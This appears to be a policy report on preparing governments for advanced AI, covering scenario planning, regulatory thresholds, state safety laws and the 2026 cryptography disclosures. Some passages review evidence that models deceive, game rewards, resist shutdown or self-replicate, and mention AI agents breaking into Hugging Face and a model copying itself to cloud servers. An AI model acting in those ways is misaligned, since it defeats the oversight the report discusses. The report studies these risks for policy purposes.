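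### Scenarios and triggers for review

Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat AGI forecasts the same way, as scenarios to prepare for. Some measures are worth having whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical staff in government and the ability to test models. The value of others depends on when it comes. Imposing strict safety rules now makes most sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see whether workers need retraining makes most sense if it is far away. Even waiting requires some early work, because a benefits system that can cope with sudden mass layoffs needs legislation long before the layoffs.

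Officials also need to know when to change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or once they automate more than half of AI research.

AI that can complete projects of several weeks could be anywhere from a month to two years away. This range assumes a threshold of two working weeks, or 80 hours. METR estimated that the best model of February 2026 could complete twelve-hour tasks at a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach 80 hours around January 2027. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks imply a length of about 2¼ hours in October 2026, doubling every five months, which would reach 80 hours at the end of 2028. Both are rough extrapolations, and requiring a higher success rate would make both dates later.

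Whether AI already automates half of AI research depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's agents did about three quarters of the work in August, measured in workdays, but in October they still completed just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A trigger like this is of little use until someone defines the measure and requires companies to track it.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers for a government response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and policy hardly changed. They would therefore use the indicators to structure regular reviews. This avoids a badly chosen automatic rule, but it also lets officials note that a threshold has been passed and do nothing. One compromise would be to make the review compulsory but leave its outcome open, and require a named minister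 to publish a decision within a month or two.

### Is it worth preparing for something so uncertain?

A simple calculation shows why planners can sometimes act without agreeing on a probability. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that preparation costs 1 unit, that an AI emergency would cause a loss of 50, and that preparation would cut the loss by 40%, which saves 20. If p is the probability of the emergency, preparation pays when:

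p × 0.4 × 50 > 1, or p > 5%

Someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both prepare, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. But if there is only a 50% chance that the preparations will be ready before the emergency, the expected saving falls to 10 units and the threshold rises to 10%.

Every input to this calculation is a guess. If the loss is 5,000 instead of 50, preparation is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.05%, and nobody can tell whether it is. Sarma and colleagues concede that this kind of argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. The argument works best for cheap measures, where acting still makes sense if the estimates change a lot. It is much less convincing for a measure that would cost a large share of a ministry's budget.

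Money governments spend preparing for AGI can't be spent on problems people have today. This matters less when the preparation also helps with current problems. A team that can test models for hacking skills is useful against today's criminals, but a detailed plan for governing superintelligence may never be useful.

Premature rules are harder to defend because compliance costs fall most heavily on start-ups, restrictions on open models can concentrate power in a few companies, and a badly drafted rule can block defensive uses of AI. Officials easily underestimate these harms because nobody can count the research that a rule prevented. Governments therefore have good reason to build expertise before writing binding rules, but less reason to delay the rules once dangerous capabilities are close, because legislation is slow.

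### Planning for crises instead of dates

In June 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which tries to describe the uncertainty without choosing a forecast. It sets out five possible worlds, including a "Slow Burn" and a "Take-off". Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such scenarios describe the future but do not identify what a government must be able to do in it.

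They find the opposite fault in Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which ranks specific threats by likelihood and impact. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Ranking threats can also lead officials to identify a threat correctly but prepare for the wrong form of it. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

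Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from defense and disaster planning. It has five steps:

1. Choose varied scenarios. The team used four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each kind, planners pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This guards against a library full of similar cases. In an American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism.
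2. List what a government might need to do. Each capability pairs an action with a target, for example "contain" with "computing power". The team listed 65.
3. Check each capability against each scenario. Does it apply? Could the government use it in time? Is it necessary, with no substitute? Raters then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. Apply a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. A worst-case rule counts only existential scenarios in which the capability helps and nothing can replace it.
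5. Repeat the exercise when conditions pass agreed signposts.

Planners can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers, which agency would take charge, and whether any law lets that agency order the cloud company to shut the servers down. They can answer these questions today without estimating how likely such an escape is.

In a pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, but not under one that counted only decisive measures. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. The raters thought existing institutions would cope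 better with biological attacks and cyberattacks than with loss of control.

These results are far too limited to base a budget on, as the team says. The method also depends on probability more than its designers suggest, because counting scenarios equally treats a very unlikely one as just as important as a fairly likely one. But unlike a predicted date for AGI, the method gives a ministry a list of gaps it can start to fill.

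### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

Planners who put loss of control on such a list will be told that it is speculative. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. For each study, three of the researchers judged whether the test measured the right thing and covered enough of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

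They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task), self-preservation, persuasion, agency and goal misgeneralization (learning a different goal from the intended one). They rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". They called autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed.

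"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean "unlikely". Many of the tests used artificial situations, and no study scored high on whether its results would hold in the real world. A realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be too risky to run. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, well before the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. However, striking results attract more attention than null results, so the 19 studies probably lean toward alarming findings.

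Uuk and colleagues ask regulators to keep funding research to improve the evidence, without dismissing the risk or taking money from better-documented ones. They would test whether models deceive people in practice, because models' answers about themselves are hard to interpret. They also want more realistic test environments, independent evaluators, and monitoring and incident reports after release. Most contentiously, they ask regulators not to require the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. That is reasonable where a good experiment would itself be dangerous, but it makes mistaken fears harder to drop. Regulators who accept it should therefore say in advance what would change their minds.

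### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, which tested the US government's crisis planning. Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards that use other problems. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the switch to these standards.

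AI had already produced some new attacks by then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain them in public. The events that followed were harder to handle:

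- 30 November: Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.
- 2 December: The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity bodies revealed that AI companies had privately reported different discoveries, which did affect cryptography in use. In their NSA press release they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.
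- 3 December: NIST (2026) declared that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.
- 5 December: OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

The joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) is the fullest account of who told whom. The companies "promptly" informed the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and moved up the switch of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

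There was good reason for secrecy, because an attacker who knew which algorithm was weak, and how, could start working on an attack while banks and hospitals still used it. But secrecy also made it hard for defenders to decide what to replace first. The NSA's guidance offered some help. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

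Public communication went badly. The NSA called for immediate action on the same day it signed a joint statement saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both messages could be true, since replacing encryption takes years, but they seemed to contradict each other. The joint statement made matters worse by attributing the discoveries to "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general. Rumors spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. By Saturday an official was assuring Caputo and colleagues that people didn't need to hoard food.

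In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that NIST should have spoken for the government because it is responsible for civilian standards. NIST vouched for its new standards but did not explain what was wrong with the cryptography that most people still use. The NSA is an awkward messenger because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so outsiders can't be sure whose interests its silence serves. Soghoian also favors briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk. This carries some risk of leaks, but a small group with access could have told the public how worried to be.

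The government's one great advantage was that replacement encryption standards already existed. NIST and the NSA had prepared for quantum computers, and the new standards happened to be immune to weaknesses that AI found first. Such a measure is useful in more than one future. But officials had no agreed way to speak to the public. A rehearsal might well have produced one, and it would have cost far less than the new standards.

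According to Soghoian, who cites a Reuters report, the NSA has since halted the laboratories' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. A halt could give defenders time if nobody else is close to the same results. But two companies found these weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a laboratory in another country could probably find them too.

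## Deciding which systems a law covers

A legislature has to describe in advance the models and companies that a rule will cover, including some that don't exist yet. The NSA didn't have this problem when it intervened over the cryptography findings, because it knew which two companies to call. Lawmakers and officials have tried four criteria: the compute used to train a model, the model's test results, the size of the company, and a written description of AGI or superintelligence.

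### Training compute

Compute is a popular threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first American statute to use it. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) gives the threshold as "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

The European Union has two thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or images, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and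 Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program does about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Take a model with 5×10^11 parameters and 2×10^13 tokens:

6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^25 operations

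This is six times the EU's upper threshold but 60% of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the same model could count as a systemic risk in the EU and fall outside the California law.

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports its training compute as 7.5×10^22 operations, which matches the formula. A developer can also estimate compute from hardware use. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trains for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which comes to 6.5×10^23 operations if the chips run at about half their top speed. At that rate, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes 5.7 million chip-hours and California's threshold of 10^26 takes 57 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching California's threshold costs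 about $114 million and reaching the EU's costs about $11 million, which a start-up could afford after one good funding round.

In many large models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N in the formula should include only those. Counting all of them can overstate the compute several times over.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count, because D includes the text that a developer collected but not the attempts that the model generates. Both SB 53 and the EU rules count this later training, but an outsider who knows only N and D can't. If reinforcement learning added another 4×10^25 operations, the model above would reach California's threshold. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's abilities out of proportion to its effect on text prediction. Three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133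 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The test settings differed, so small gaps mean little, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar pattern across the industry. The rate of progress on its index nearly doubled around April 2024, roughly when the laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

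Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while people use it. A model that reasons for longer usually does better on hard problems. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, so a million tokens of reasoning from the model above take about 10^18 operations. That is about one sixty-millionth of its training compute, and it does not count toward either threshold, even if the model could not solve the problem without it.

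Someone who retrains another company's model takes on a provider's EU duties if the retraining uses more than a third of the original compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For the model in the example, a third is 2×10^25 operations. If the original posed systemic risk, the European Commission (2025) presumes that the modified model does too. The threshold spares small firms that adapt a model to their own documents. But stripping out a model's safety training takes far less than a third of its compute, so compute is the wrong measure of that danger.

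### How a compute line erodes

A fixed line also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed after t years for a model that once took 10^26 operations is:

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

This falls below the EU's upper line after 15 months and is well below it, at about 3×10^24, after two years. The result is sensitive to the rate. With a threefold yearly gain, it would take a little over two years to fall below the line.

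Small developers may benefit more slowly than this. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In its invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. A single yearly rate measured on large models will therefore overstate what somebody with a small cluster can do.

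But compute thresholds are already missing models from the leading laboratories. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" in California, but many of its models are not "frontier models", so the duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover them.

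Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, went further, saying that reliance on the 10^26 line had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His claim is hard to check, because OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in and McCandlish said Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data. Since June, Anthropic has urged a line of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects that the lower line would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

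David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects to the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. He puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and argues that the lower cutoff would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In October he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

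Sacks has a point about cost. A compute threshold that costs $11 million to reach this year will cost less next year, and many ordinary companies will cross it. His figure for the frontier is harder to defend after Anthropic's disclosure, since some record-setting models used less than a tenth of that compute. Both problems arise because the threshold is fixed while chips get cheaper, which brings more unremarkable models over it, and methods improve, which lets capable models stay under it.

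One remedy is to let officials change a law's scope. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general the power to adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed this power and instead asked the state's technology department for an annual report, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly. The department can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. This protects companies from sudden changes, but at a rate of sixfold a year, even a one-year delay matters.

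According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the EU's 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Because the test depends on the most advanced models, a model could stop meeting it once newer models overtake it, even if it is just as dangerous as when it was released.

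### Tested capability

It seems more sensible to regulate what a model can do. The United States took a step in this direction on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The government asks to see covered models early, in a review that developers join voluntarily.

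A threshold based on test results avoids most of the problems with one based on compute. A model that is good at hacking will do well on the tests whether its ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or more computation when answering. A more efficient training method does not bring it below the threshold.

The drawback is that the tests are secret. There are decent reasons for this, since developers could train on published tests, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But a developer can't run classified tests on its own model, so it has to ask the government whether the model is covered. The order lets agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", which may be good enough for a voluntary program. If the designation carried a fine, companies would reasonably want to know what they had to avoid, and a court probably would too.

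The tests also cover only one kind of danger. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Extending the method to biology is possible but slow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success rates measures how much the model adds. Some developers name such abilities in advance in their safety frameworks, for example helping people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction. A law could copy these descriptions, but a trial with human volunteers can take longer than the time between two model releases.

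Capability thresholds also become less useful over time, although in a different way from compute thresholds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard test of language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Once most new models score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes exceptional models from ordinary ones. This isn't always a problem for a safety rule, because if every new model can break into a power station's computers, the rule should cover them all. But officials who want to concentrate on the most dangerous models will need harder tests.

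A capability test also can't be run until a model exists, so the NSA can't designate one in advance. A compute threshold can apply while a company is still planning the training run. Test results also depend on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a model could fall on either side of a threshold depending on which software the testers chose. A rule based on capability should specify the harness, or at least require testers to use the best one they can find.

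### Company size

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports. California's SB 53 applies the same threshold to the previous year's revenue to decide which developers over the compute line are "large frontier developers," according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of SB 53's stricter duties apply only to these companies.

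California's $500 million revenue threshold uses a figure that accountants already measure, and a company that earns that much can afford a compliance department. The threshold also excludes universities and most start-ups. It was partly a political compromise, since legislators raised it from $100 million while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. By the estimate above, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about $114 million of chip time, and investors have given far more than that to AI companies with hardly any sales. Such a company, or one that gives its model weights away, could train a model as capable as Anthropic's and still count as "small". California also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large there until 2028.

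Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that some critics also worry about a "regulatory cliff". A company with $499 million in revenue has a reason to delay its next sale or spin off a division. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so spinning off a division that remains an affiliate would not help. A fast-growing laboratory also seems unlikely to turn down customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, though it might if the duties were much heavier.

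California has not settled whom to cover either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

### Definitions in words

A legislature could also name the thing it is worried about. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do this in their bill to ban superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal.

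The broader definition covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The narrower definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

Models now on sale would probably meet the broader definition, though much depends on which humans they are compared with, which the summary does not specify. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of an average adult in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games. Most people would call that a broad range, and the wording doesn't require a model to be ahead in most things. If the comparison is with a competent professional, the answer is less clear, because none of the models that Hong tried at Epoch AI met the standard expected of the staff there. But the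 clause about easy modification makes models more likely to qualify, because a developer can often raise a model's performance a lot by giving it better notes and tools.

The bill against superintelligence defines something closer to a fairly undemanding version of AGI. To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, a system has to outperform people at most paid work, whereas the bill covers a system that only matches them at a broad range of tasks.

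Sanders may not intend to ban the chatbots that people already use. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, his office described the bill as outlawing systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would exclude systems that only match it. The final wording could be more precise, since Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the bill on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It would need to be more precise because the bill would send violators to prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

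The definition based on disempowerment is closer to what the sponsors fear, and no current chatbot obviously meets it. But it would be hard to prove that a system does. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, and the evidence that Uuk and colleagues reviewed was mostly from artificial settings. A prosecutor would have to argue from indirect signs, such as success at hacking or at avoiding shutdown. The law would then depend on capability tests again, and it would be clearer to write them into the rules, which the new agency that the bill proposes could do.

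### "Super Intelligence" as the federal name for AI

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, made the vocabulary harder to use. It directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House said the old name understated what the technology can now do.

The order defines the new term "Super Intelligence" the way an existing statute defines AI, as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. This definition includes spam filters and software that recommends films, so both now count as Super Intelligence in federal usage.

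The order changed very little law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order applies to new letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording, so a company that had no duties under federal AI law on 28 September still had none the next day.

Trump told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress within 60 days, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The deadline was 28 November. Wiley expects the changes to affect several statutes, including the CHIPS and Science Act, and warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards. A company that operates in several jurisdictions would then have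 to check whether two terms in its compliance manual mean the same thing.

American officials already use different terms for AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" and "AI" appeared on the same State Department page. The day after Trump's order, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence in the older sense.

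The word therefore has at least three meanings in American politics: any AI at all (the executive branch), AI that matches people at many tasks (the Sanders bill), and AI far beyond the best humans (most researchers and, roughly, Lieu). The federal term differs from the researchers' term only by capital letters and a space, so the two sound the same when read aloud. A ban on "superintelligence" that relied on the executive branch's definition would outlaw spam filters. Nobody is proposing such a ban, and a judge would look first at the definition in the statute itself. But public debate has no such definition to rely on, as the rumors after the joint statement on cryptography showed. Drafters would do better to avoid the word and name the ability or compute threshold they mean.

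### Combining the methods

| Method | Example | When a developer knows | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 (EU), 10^26 (California) | Before training | Cheap to calculate | Better methods put capable models under the line |
| Tested capability | "Covered frontier model" (Executive Order 14409) | Once there is a model to test | Measures the danger itself | Slow, and limited to the dangers tested |
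| Company size | $500 million a year (New York, California) | At the end of the year | Spares small firms | Misses rich companies with few sales |
| Definition in words | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Perhaps only after a court ruling | Names what voters fear | Readers disagree about what it covers |

Legislators can join these thresholds with "and" or with "or", and the choice matters about as much as the numbers. California's stricter duties apply only to companies that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so if either becomes outdated, companies drop out of coverage. In the EU, a model is covered if it passes the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it. Officials can therefore close a gap without a new law, but this discretion also lets them overreach.

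A reasonable compromise would be to use compute as a filter and capability as the test. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than a fairly low threshold of compute, perhaps 10^25 operations, and submit test results. Only models that proved dangerous would face costly duties. This answers much of Sacks's objection, because a start-up whose harmless model crossed the threshold would have to do some paperwork and little else. The filter would still miss capable models trained with less compute, so someone would have to lower the threshold every year or two.

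A regulator would also need to know how much compute each model took, but most laboratories keep that secret from competitors. McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's figures had a commercial cost, and other developers have no obvious reason to publish theirs unless a law requires it.

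## Disclosure duties, outside audits and liability

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish how they manage dangerous models and report serious accidents. None of the three lets officials reject a model because it is dangerous. The laws are meant to make companies take more care by letting outsiders see what they are doing and by making mistakes cost them money. The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Neither approach does very well when tested against the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

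### What the state laws require

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's main parts as published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. New York then amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely tracks the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is therefore a fair guide to all three.

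The heaviest duties fall on developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. Such a company must:

- Publish a framework. It describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.
- Publish a report with each new model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.
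- Send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- Report "critical safety incidents" by a deadline.

Developers write their own frameworks and choose the thresholds, but the law then requires them to follow what they wrote. New York can fine a developer for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about it. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a vague promise is harder to break. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

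The definition of an incident is narrow. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Only four events count as critical safety incidents:

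- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

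The main differences between the states are in timing and audits:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
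| First public summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 72 hours begin only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. The reports stay confidential in both states, and the public gets a yearly summary without company names. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The public can also report incidents in California through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

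Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before the governor signed it, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can require the work to be done on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

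This audit checks compliance, which is narrower than safety. If a company's framework allows it to test hacking agents with weak monitoring, an auditor could find that the company complied fully. Still, an auditor with access to internal records can find out, when outsiders can't, that a company failed to provide the constant monitoring it promised.

The fines are small relative to large developers' finances. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's legislators first set the maximum fines ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.015% for a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion. It is also one ten-thousandth of $30 billion, the minimum OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September (Basu,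 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

A fine of F deters a company from breaking a rule when:

q × F > S

Here q is the chance that the state catches and fines the company, and S is what the company saves by breaking the rule. If q is 50% and F is $3 million, the fine deters only violations that save less than $1.5 million. Fines can add up over several violations, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. The penalties are probably large enough to make companies file their paperwork, which is cheap, but too small to make them delay a profitable model.

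### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses the federal term for AI in general. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

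1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal checking team. It tests whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
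3. An outside auditor or evaluator. This gives an independent opinion on the same question.
4. A committee of independent board members. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it oversees the repairs.

Banks organize risk management in much the same way. Each layer can catch problems that the previous one missed or chose not to report, provided it has enough information and can make the company act.

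The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committee is less firm, because each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

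The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The task force can call the companies to meetings and publish what they promise, but the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

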